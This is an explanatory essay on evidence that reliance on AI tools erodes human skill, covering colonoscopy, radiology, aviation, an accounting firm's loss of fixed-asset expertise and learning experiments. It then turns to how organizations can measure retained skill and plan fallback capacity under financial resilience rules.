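The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is widely used to measure quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video to help the doctor find them.

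Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The trial assigned AI by date, so the AI processor switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Doctors therefore still did many colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and they did not choose which ones.

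The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues compared about three months before the AI was introduced with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre to allow for the doctors getting used to the AI.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
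| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In the main comparison, which uses the 1,443 procedures done without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The interval accounts for chance but not for other changes in the clinics. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Detection fell at all four centres, and most of the endoscopists did worse. It fell most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points, at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues concede that these larger falls could be regression to the mean, the tendency for ordinary results to follow unusually good ones.

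The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other explanations, such as workload, remain possible. The centres did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier schedule could have left doctors more tired or with less time. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the increase may have distorted the result. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

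*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a hospital study in Montreal, provides some evidence against tiredness as an explanation for lower unaided detection. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 39.4% of the first three procedures of their day and in 40.9% of later ones. With AI, the rate dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%. A long day therefore does not necessarily lower unaided detection, but the study did not test the effect of several busier months.

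The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in 14.8% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group also included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection, and that the fall in detection remained after statistical adjustment. But they did not know why 37% of patients had a colonoscopy, so they could only partly adjust for the reason.

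Detection in AI-assisted procedures was also lower than expected. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. If the doctors had lost no skill, their detection rate might have risen from 28.4% to about 36% with AI, but it was 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had weakened doctors' performance in the unaided control procedures. But the data also fit a heavier workload or patients with fewer growths to find, either of which would have lowered detection with or without AI.

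Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues had defended the short window by arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons other than AI. The same reasoning makes rapid skill loss less likely too. The doctors had also kept practising unaided, and the number of unaided procedures in the analysis fell by only 18%.

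Lower effort explains the fall better than lost skill does, and is close to the explanation Budzyń and colleagues favour. They write that clinicians used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while AI was running, and a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. In remarks printed in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk called the fall "a genuine change in behavior". A patient whose doctor misses a growth is no better off if the cause was inattention, but the remedy differs. A clinic might restore attention with a reminder, while lost skill needs retraining.

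### Norway, Japan and the United States

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue.

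The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval is consistent with a lasting fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which took most of them about two years, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

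Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors did their unaided procedures while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect would be better explained by doctors making less effort than by their skills atrophying.

A Japanese study makes this harder to accept as the whole explanation. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years while half of its endoscopy rooms had AI, so doctors there also kept using it. Across 4,712 matched colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and stayed about the same among the rest. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes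 this result as reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. (It also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 were veterans.) Since every doctor had access to AI, three years of learning could again have hidden a loss of skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, questions the use of the detection rate as a measure. It points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the detection rate no longer indicates thoroughness as it did before AI. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per unaided colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before AI was introduced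 and 0.063 after), but there were so few that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

All these studies lack a comparison group, but a study of US veterans' hospitals has one. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) report on hospitals, some of which were randomly selected to receive AI devices. Detection rose by 4.2 points at the 42 facilities with AI and fell by 0.7 points at the 97 without it. Researchers using a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed a fall like the one at hospitals without AI to the technology, though it is far smaller than the Polish fall. Dominitz and colleagues say that the effect on skill "remains undetermined", since they did not measure unaided performance separately at the hospitals with AI. Switching the devices off at those hospitals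 on random days, as in the Polish trial, would make that measurement possible.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes skill loss as a "signal", a finding that can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. Of the nine studies Sánchez appraised, only the Polish paper examines skill retention. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, which also considers a trial that found no change, calls the studies inconsistent. That seems right, as their results differ on whether unaided performance falls at all. None of the studies shows that a fall in unaided performance is a loss of skill.

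### What radiology measures instead

Detailed records of how radiologists use AI exist, but they mostly measure reliance rather than skill. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun to defer to the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the data fit either explanation. In either case, the rejection rates don't measure how many clots the radiologists could find without AI.

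Patient deaths stayed roughly level while the number of these scans that each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, so there is no sign that the growing agreement did harm. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the effect on diagnostic skill next. Eight sites received the tool at different times over three years, so the researchers can compare sites that already had it with those still waiting for it.

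Other radiology findings are easy to mistake for skill loss. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Paola Clauser noted that experienced mammogram readers judged the AI's false alarms well but tended to go along with it when it missed something. This is automation bias, and the same reader might spot the cancer without the AI. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight trainee radiologists scored 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on demand and with AI built into the display. Comparing those conditions shows how much the tool helps while people have it. To detect skill loss, researchers would have to compare the trainees' unaided scores before and after a long period of use.

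*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a workshop in which researchers asked two dosimetrists, who plan radiation treatment, to create a plan from scratch without their usual AI. The researchers took the result as a vivid example of deskilling. Any department could repeat the exercise in an afternoon, but the researchers tested only two people and had no earlier scores for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much skill had been lost.

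### Pilots and the parts of a skill

Aviation researchers have a much longer history of testing people who work with automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the pilots' manual skills stayed largely intact, but they had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The study tested the pilots at a single point in their careers, so it is weaker evidence of decline than a comparison with their own earlier flying would be.

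Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that manual skill erodes too. They had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less recent practice flew less precisely. The two results are compatible if hand-flying skill fades slowly and only precise tasks reveal the loss. But pilots who fly by hand less also differ in other ways, such as age and the routes they fly, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of disuse either.

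Colonoscopy also takes both skill in handling the scope and judgment. The Polish doctors failed to reach the far end of the bowel in 0.5% of unaided procedures before AI was introduced and 1.2% afterwards, a total of 12 failures. A test of handling alone would have shown little wrong, even though detection had dropped by a fifth.

Regulators and airlines mostly track how much pilots practise. US rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and pilots also take regular simulator checks. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned of an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Airlines can use flight recorder data to count the minutes flown with the autopilot off. These counts are easy to collect and reliable, but their validity is limited because a pilot can steer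 by hand while the flight computer still does the navigation. The pilot then practises steering, which Casner and colleagues found largely intact, but not the skills they found weaker.

### What a valid test costs

Measuring skill directly requires regular unaided tests and many cases. For an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 30% to 25%, a clinic needs about 1,250 unaided colonoscopies before introducing AI and as many after. Adding a comparison group of equal size raises the total from about 2,500 to about 10,000, because the second group adds its own random variation. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, which is enough to detect a five-point change only if the two groups are pooled.

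Individual doctors are harder still to assess. With 100 procedures before AI and 100 after, chance alone can move a doctor's rate by 13 percentage points in either direction. Three of the experienced Norwegian doctors did better after AI and three did worse, as one would expect if nothing had changed. An insurer whose assessors get 5% of claims wrong would need about 2,200 independently checked claims in each period to detect a rise to 7%.

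Testing workers without AI may also harm the people they serve during the test. If AI raises detection by 4.9 points, the difference between the two groups of veterans' hospitals, then examining 1,250 patients without it would leave about 60 with a growth that the doctor would otherwise have found. Most such growths are small, and Budzyń and colleagues note that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI, in which case the test would not harm patients. The stakes look higher in breast screening. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. AI also cut the reading workload by 44%, so a hospital that reads scans without it needs many more hours of radiologists' time.

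Radiologists can reduce the risk by reading each scan before looking at the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on lung scans, argues that this order preserves their diagnostic skill. Reading in this order added an average of 78 seconds per scan, although the estimate was so uncertain that the true increase could be zero. The hospital gets an unaided reading of every scan without denying patients the AI's help. But radiologists who know the AI will check their work may look less carefully, as in the mammography study.

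Testing staff on stored cases with known answers puts no patient at risk. People usually know they are being tested, so they may try harder than on an ordinary day. If the organization also records performance on days when the AI is off, it can use this difference to tell lost skill from unused skill. Staff who do badly on both have probably lost the skill, while those who do badly only on the days without AI still have it but are not using it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling such days for practice and auditing performance with and without AI separately. An insurer could run days without AI more safely than a hospital because it can hold back decision letters until someone has checked the answers.

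## Skill loss in the organization as a whole

An organization can lose a skill through staff turnover even if no employee gets worse at it. Suppose an insurer has 20 assessors who learned the job before the AI arrived. Each year 15% of those remaining leave, and their replacements learn to work only with the AI. About nine of the original assessors, who can assess a claim unaided, remain after five years and about four after ten. The insurer could test its assessors every year and find that none had got worse, whereas the Polish endoscopists' own detection rates fell.

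If some newcomers do learn to work unaided, the share of staff who can do so follows a simple rule:

share next year = (1 − turnover) × share this year + turnover × share of newcomers who learn

The share of the department that can work unaided drifts towards the share of newcomers who learn to do so, whatever level it starts from. If half of newcomers learn, about half of the department will eventually be able to work unaided, whether people typically stay for three years or thirty. Turnover affects only how soon this happens. The rule assumes that the department stays the same size and that skilled people are no more likely to leave than anyone else.

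### An accounting firm without its software

The second assumption failed at a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees, called AccComp in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers went there to ask accountants about automation in general and found several struggling with work that software had done for them until the year before.

The work was fixed asset accounting, which spreads the cost of things like buildings and machines over the years a company uses them. Finnish rules allow this yearly cost, called depreciation, to differ between a company's accounts and its tax return. Somebody has to track the difference, because it becomes hard to trace after a few years of neglect. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing.

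AccComp introduced a specialized program, FAMSyst, in 2008. Accountants entered what each asset had cost and how to depreciate it. FAMSyst calculated the depreciation, matched the accounts to the tax figures and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed, and the accountants rarely found a mistake.

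In 2015 managers replaced FAMSyst and the main accounting system with a single package. They had no complaint about FAMSyst but wanted everybody on the same platform. The new package had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. An earlier conference paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), describes how the accountants had tried to tell managers what the new system needed, but couldn't give a full list because they didn't know everything the old one did. The company left out what someone had described as a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences.

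Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the differences, and according to the conference paper this went on for two years. AccComp had to pay the vendor's consultants to trace the errors and correct the tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

Sue, one of the accountants (the names are pseudonyms), had managed fixed assets by hand before FAMSyst and had forgotten how. Amy, another accountant, joined at about the time FAMSyst arrived. She could handle standard cases but had never learned the manual work behind the difficult ones. A test of skill atrophy would have detected Sue's loss but not the gap in Amy's skills, since Amy had little manual skill to lose.

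To recover, the accountants opened old client records in FAMSyst's offline interface and exported its forms to Excel to work out how the program had calculated its figures. They studied the tax rules and wrote manuals. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent staff on outside courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, skills were clearly improving. The recovery depended partly on the old program's records and on a vendor that was still willing to help. A company that lost access to an online AI service might have neither.

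### How the checking stopped

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the erosion with a causal loop diagram, which shows how an effect can feed back into its own cause. Accountants can lighten the burden of a task by working at it attentively until they are good at it, which takes years, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. Once the software has removed the burden, they have less reason to learn to do the task themselves.

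After months without an error, the accountants become complacent. They stop following the steps of the calculation, keeping up with tax law and checking reports before sending them. At AccComp they rarely pressed the key that displayed FAMSyst's reasoning. Amy stopped paying attention during training on new rules because the software would apply them anyway, and a colleague, Mary, pasted its suggested answers into replies to the tax office. As their skills fade from lack of practice, the accountants find the task harder to do by hand and have even more reason to leave it to the software.

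In another loop, the software saved time and the company performed better, so managers saw no reason to spend money on maintaining skills. They had appointed one accountant as FAMSyst's "key user", who attended outside training and was supposed to pass the knowledge on. Outside training was optional for everybody else, and nobody tested their skills in this area. The key user disliked the decision to withdraw FAMSyst and left soon afterwards, when the company needed that person most.

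In this model, reliance erodes skill only if people also stop paying attention. Accountants who let the software do every calculation but regularly worked out why it had produced a figure would keep much of their understanding. Two firms with the same decision share could therefore lose skill at very different rates. Providing explanations in the software is not enough to prevent the loss. FAMSyst's explanations seem to have reassured the accountants that they could look things up if they ever needed to, and they seldom did.

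The evidence for the loops is thin. Only four people had experienced the erosion first-hand, and they described it from memory. No one had measured their skills before, during or after the years with FAMSyst. Other professional accountants reviewed the diagram and found it useful, which makes it plausible but doesn't show how common such erosion is or how fast it happens. AccComp used the software for seven years according to the later paper, but for over a decade according to the earlier one.

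### What a survey would have missed

The case is stronger evidence about measurement. While FAMSyst was running, neither the accountants nor their managers noticed that skills were eroding. Amy recalled having "no worries whatsoever". The team leader, who had managed the introduction of FAMSyst and knew the work well, said that nobody had recognized the possibility at the time. (The researchers' notes on the interviews do include someone raising it and nobody acting on it.)

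Staff asked to rate their own skills in any of those years would probably have given reassuring answers. Other indicators looked good too. The tax office was raising fewer queries than before, and attendance records would have shown Amy as trained.

The head of the unit, an expert in fixed assets, discovered the problem after the withdrawal by asking an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant replied that they came from the FAMSyst report. Any manager could have taken a minute to ask that question in 2010. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues similarly suggest that, since skill is hard to measure directly, organizations could ask whether people can describe the steps of their work and how they check the results. They did not test how well the answers predict skill.

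### Skills that never form

Amy's situation is easier to study than Sue's, because researchers can give people something new to learn instead of waiting years for them to forget what they know. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

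The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the marks (the paper reports 17%). They were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes. Programmers ran into a median of three errors without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned from fixing their errors.

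They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
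| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored 65%, while those who gradually handed over the work to it scored 35%. Both groups took 22 minutes, so an employer looking only at finished work and hours could not tell them apart. But the groups were tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

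The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library, which is a small part of a programmer's job. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole task to leave people with even less understanding, but did not test this. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So the problem may arise for experienced staff too, whenever they have to learn something new.

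Scores achieved with AI can be a misleading measure of what people can do without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand school pupils. Access to GPT-4 raised grades on mathematics practice problems by 48%, but when pupils later worked without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of pupils who had never had access. A GPT-4 tutor with safeguards for learning raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. A teacher who looked only at the practice grades would have overestimated what pupils had learned, and an insurer that assesses its trainees on claims they settled with AI risks the same mistake.

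### When people learn from AI

AI can also leave people better at working without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards than the others, who scored 56.3%. The AI group was still 5.1 points ahead a week later.

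The contrast with Shen and Tamkin's result may come from what people were trying to do. The students knew a test was coming and that their pay depended on how well they did. The programmers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. A claims department with daily targets is more like the programmers' experiment. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed in other ways. An employer could easily test it by telling some trainees that they will have to do the work unaided next month.

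How people used AI mattered in both studies. Students who mainly asked for explanations still had their gains in test scores a week later, while those who had the AI draft their essays lost the improvement in essay quality once they no longer had the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues that reversed the usual roles by having an AI assess and guide 968 participants as they practised responding to people with empathy. The participants improved by nearly one standard deviation on most of the measures.

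Evidence from workplaces is scarcer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant had been trained on conversations by the most successful agents. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), the assistant spread their practices to novices, whose productivity rose most. Contractor and Reyes count this as a case of AI helping workers learn. An organization might use such a tool to spread a skill that only a few people have. But the assistant could be trained this way only because some agents were already good at the job, and if the product changes, someone will have to work out the new answers.

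*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomized experiment on a problem-solving task, found that participants kept part of the improvement from AI once they could no longer use it. The paper describes this as short-run performance, not lasting skill.

Other workplace studies measure how people work while they have AI. In research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Frank Nagle and colleagues followed more than 187,000 developers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, over two years. The developers spent more of their time coding and less managing projects, and the change was greatest among the less able developers. Nagle concludes that companies are wrong to cut entry-level jobs. He may well be right, but records of how developers spend their time can't show what they could do without Copilot. *Generative AI in Action* (2026),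 a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved problems.

Fan calls this the stock–formation gap. Usage data cover millions of conversations, but these mostly come from people using skills they already have (the stock), and the data are of very little use for measuring whether anyone is acquiring new ones (formation). Experiments measure learning, but with about a thousand participants at most. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skill across a whole population. The exceptions are platforms with built-in assessment, such as competitive programming sites. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds a change in how competitive programmers practise that is consistent with using AI. The change came from newer cohorts practising differently, not from established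 users changing their habits. A company that tracks only its existing staff would have trouble seeing such a change.

### Counting the people who can still do it

An organization that wants to know whether it is losing a skill could count the people certified to do the task unaided. The count is easy to audit, but it depends heavily on the test. Amy and Mary were experienced in standard depreciation, so they might both have passed a test of standard cases. The test would have to include the rare cases that cause trouble.

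The test would also have to be taken without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers had to change platforms and record people's screens. A certificate from an online test taken at home may therefore be very weak evidence of unaided skill. People can also revise for a test they know is coming. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers took the assistant away without warning partway through a series of fraction problems, which is closer to what happens when a system fails.

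Certificates also go out of date. Tracking the time since each person last did the task unaided would have revealed the problem at AccComp early, because by 2010 most of the accountants would have gone about two years without doing it. Airlines already track recent practice. However, this measure doesn't show how well people did the task, and newcomers who have never done it have no date to report. If a manager averages only the dates that exist, hiring people who can't do the work won't change the figure. The share of all staff who have done the task unaided within, say, six months is a better measure, because it counts those who never have as failures.

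By the rule at the start of this section, the share of newcomers who learn the work matters most in the long run. The insurer could measure it by testing newcomers without AI at the end of their first year, however they had trained. The share trained without AI is a less reliable measure, because people can learn with AI if they use it to understand the work, and can take a manual course without learning anything. If the insurer stops hiring juniors, as the fall in job postings for adjusters suggests some may be doing, there will be no newcomers to test. The last good figure might then stay on the dashboard for years, so the number of newcomers should appear beside it.

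Expert turnover gives an early warning only if the organization knows who its experts are. One departure from a team of ten is 10% turnover whether the person leaving is a recent recruit or the only one who understands the tax rules. Software teams sometimes ask how many people would have to leave before nobody understood a system. At AccComp, the number for fixed assets was probably one or two. Past turnover would also have been a poor guide there, because the key user left in response to the withdrawal. Low turnover can also be misleading if all the experts are close to retirement.

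The most informative single figure would be the number of people who have recently handled a difficult case alone and got it right. It takes more work to collect than the others, since someone has to choose the cases and check the answers, though an organization that already runs continuity drills could collect it during them. It does not measure how much work those people could get through.

### Which skills to let go

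Some old skills, like long division in an accounting office, are not worth keeping, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that maintaining them takes time away from learning useful ones. AccComp's team leader says in their conference paper that automation is the way to go in a business with such thin margins, but that he could never undervalue know-how.

As a practical test, an organization can let a skill go if no one is still accountable for checking the machine's work or for replacing the machine if it becomes unavailable. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for their clients' tax reports, and serious misconduct could lead to higher taxes for the company or prison for the accountant. So they needed to understand those reports no matter how reliable FAMSyst was.

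The test also applies to parts of a skill. The accountants did not need to calculate depreciation quickly by hand, but they did need to know that the differences had to be allocated. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction when they left code writing out of their quiz, reasoning that people can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. They tested whether people could read and debug code and understand the concepts.

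Accountability doesn't always require the old skill. If an AI assesses claims better than any employee, having an employee repeat its work may add more errors than it removes. The person responsible could instead compare the AI with a second system, or have independent investigators examine a sample of claims. They would need to know how to run these checks and recognize a bad result, and the insurer should measure that skill.

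An organization can also buy expertise from outside, as AccComp did when it hired the vendor's consultants. This may be cheaper than keeping everyone in practice, but it gives the vendor more bargaining power. It also works only if someone else has kept the skill. One insurer can safely stop training assessors if it can hire them from its competitors, but not if the competitors have stopped training them too.

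## Fallback capacity: carrying on without the system

If the AI stopped tomorrow, the people who can still work unaided might get through all of the work or only a little of it. Fallback capacity is the fraction of the required work that an organization can do to standard, in the time allowed, without the AI system:

fallback capacity = work done to standard and on time without the AI ÷ work required

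Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims due each day and still employs 40 qualified assessors, who can each settle 10 claims a day by hand. When the AI is off, they can settle 400 claims a day, so fallback capacity is 40%. The other 600 are added to the backlog each day, which reaches 1,800 claims after three days.

The ratio is easy to get wrong. Assessors who hurry might settle 15 claims a day each, which would raise the figure to 60%, but only if their decisions still meet the insurer's standard. If 300 of the 1,000 claims can wait a month, only 700 are due, and settling 400 of them gives 57%. The 40 assessors presumably also have other work. If they spend half their day on disputed claims that the AI never handles, they have time to settle only 200 of the others, and the true figure is 20%.

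The ratio also depends on how long the AI is unavailable. In the first hours, people look for old forms and passwords. Over several weeks, the insurer can bring back retired assessors or hire contractors, though its own staff will tire. So the ratio needs a stated duration, such as 40% over three days.

Fallback capacity can fall even if no one leaves or forgets anything. If the AI lets the insurer take on twice as many customers, 2,000 claims are due each day and the same 40 assessors can cover only 20% of them. A manager who tracks only retained expertise would miss this decline.

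### From a ratio to pass or fail

Whether 40% is enough depends on how much disruption is acceptable. An impact tolerance is the longest or largest disruption of a service that an organization or its regulator will accept. Suppose the insurer's board decides that no more than 1,500 claims may ever be overdue. Dividing that by the daily shortfall gives the longest outage the insurer can get through:

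1,500 ÷ 600 = 2.5 days

The insurer passes a two-day test but fails a three-day one. It could pass the three-day test by adding ten assessors, which would cut the shortfall to 500 claims a day. It could also pass by raising the tolerance to 1,800 claims, which would cost nothing but wouldn't help claimants.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes how UK financial regulators already apply this kind of test to technology in general. The rules come from the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. A firm must identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, and map the resources each one depends on. It must then show that it can stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The transitional period for firms to prepare ended in 2025.

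For the insurer, the service is settling claims and the tolerance is 1,500 overdue claims. The map would include the AI model, the servers it runs on, the assessors and the phone lines. A severe but plausible scenario might be a storm that doubles the number of claims to 2,000 a day while the model's provider is down. The assessors still settle 400 a day, so the shortfall is 1,600 and the insurer breaches its tolerance before the end of the first day. In ordinary weather, it would have lasted two and a half days.

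The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, similarly requires financial firms to manage IT risks, classify and report incidents, test their resilience and monitor their suppliers. It also sets up official oversight of critical technology suppliers. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

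Shelby argues that both sets of rules already cover AI, since an AI system that supports a financial service is a resource like any other. The rules also cover whether a firm can carry on without a system, which most AI regulation leaves out. The EU's AI Act and similar frameworks focus on whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, but a system can be all of these and still be a firm's only way of making payments.

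Pass-or-fail results can mislead a regulator comparing firms, because firms set their own tolerances. An insurer with a fallback capacity of 10% and a very generous tolerance might pass, while one with 60% and a strict tolerance might fail. The regulator also needs each firm's fallback capacity, tolerance and scenario.

### Shelby's matrix

Shelby suspects that many firms leave AI out of these exercises because the staff who vet AI models and the staff who plan for disruption rarely share a register. Shelby infers this from how firms organize themselves and has no count of firms that do so. In July 2026, Shelby proposed a five-step remedy that reuses the services and tolerances firms have already defined.

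A firm begins by listing every AI component behind each important service. This includes components inside purchased products, which nobody may have registered as AI. Next, it classifies each component by criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how badly the service would suffer if the component failed. Substitutability is how easily the firm could keep the service going without it. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could revert to a reduced or manual process within its impact tolerance, and irreducible if the firm has no workable fallback. The two classifications produce four tiers:

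| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurances from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and try to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working without the component, and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch for its spread into critical services |
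| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

The firm then extends its impact tolerances to cover wrong answers as well as missing ones, and tests its fallbacks by using them. Finally, it lists everything it gets from each provider. One provider might supply a customer-service chatbot, some office tools and a program that reads new customers' documents. These might not be critical individually, but a failure at the provider would stop them all at once.

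Shelby considers the fallback step the most consequential and the most neglected, writing that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but it protects them only if they have enough people who can still do the work without the AI and who practise doing it. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and the component irreducible, regardless of what is in the firm's register. Excel was a fictional fallback in this sense for the Finnish accountants in the previous section.

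A component can also change tier without anyone deciding that it should. In one of Shelby's invented examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions and keeps a contact centre with enough staff to take over, which puts the assistant in Tier 2. The assistant works well, so the firm is tempted to shrink the contact centre. If it keeps cutting staff, those who remain will eventually be unable to handle the calls, and the assistant will have moved to Tier 1. In another, a bank replaces a rule-based program for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. The model is in Tier 1 if the bank scraps the old program, but the bank could avoid that by keeping the rules up to date.

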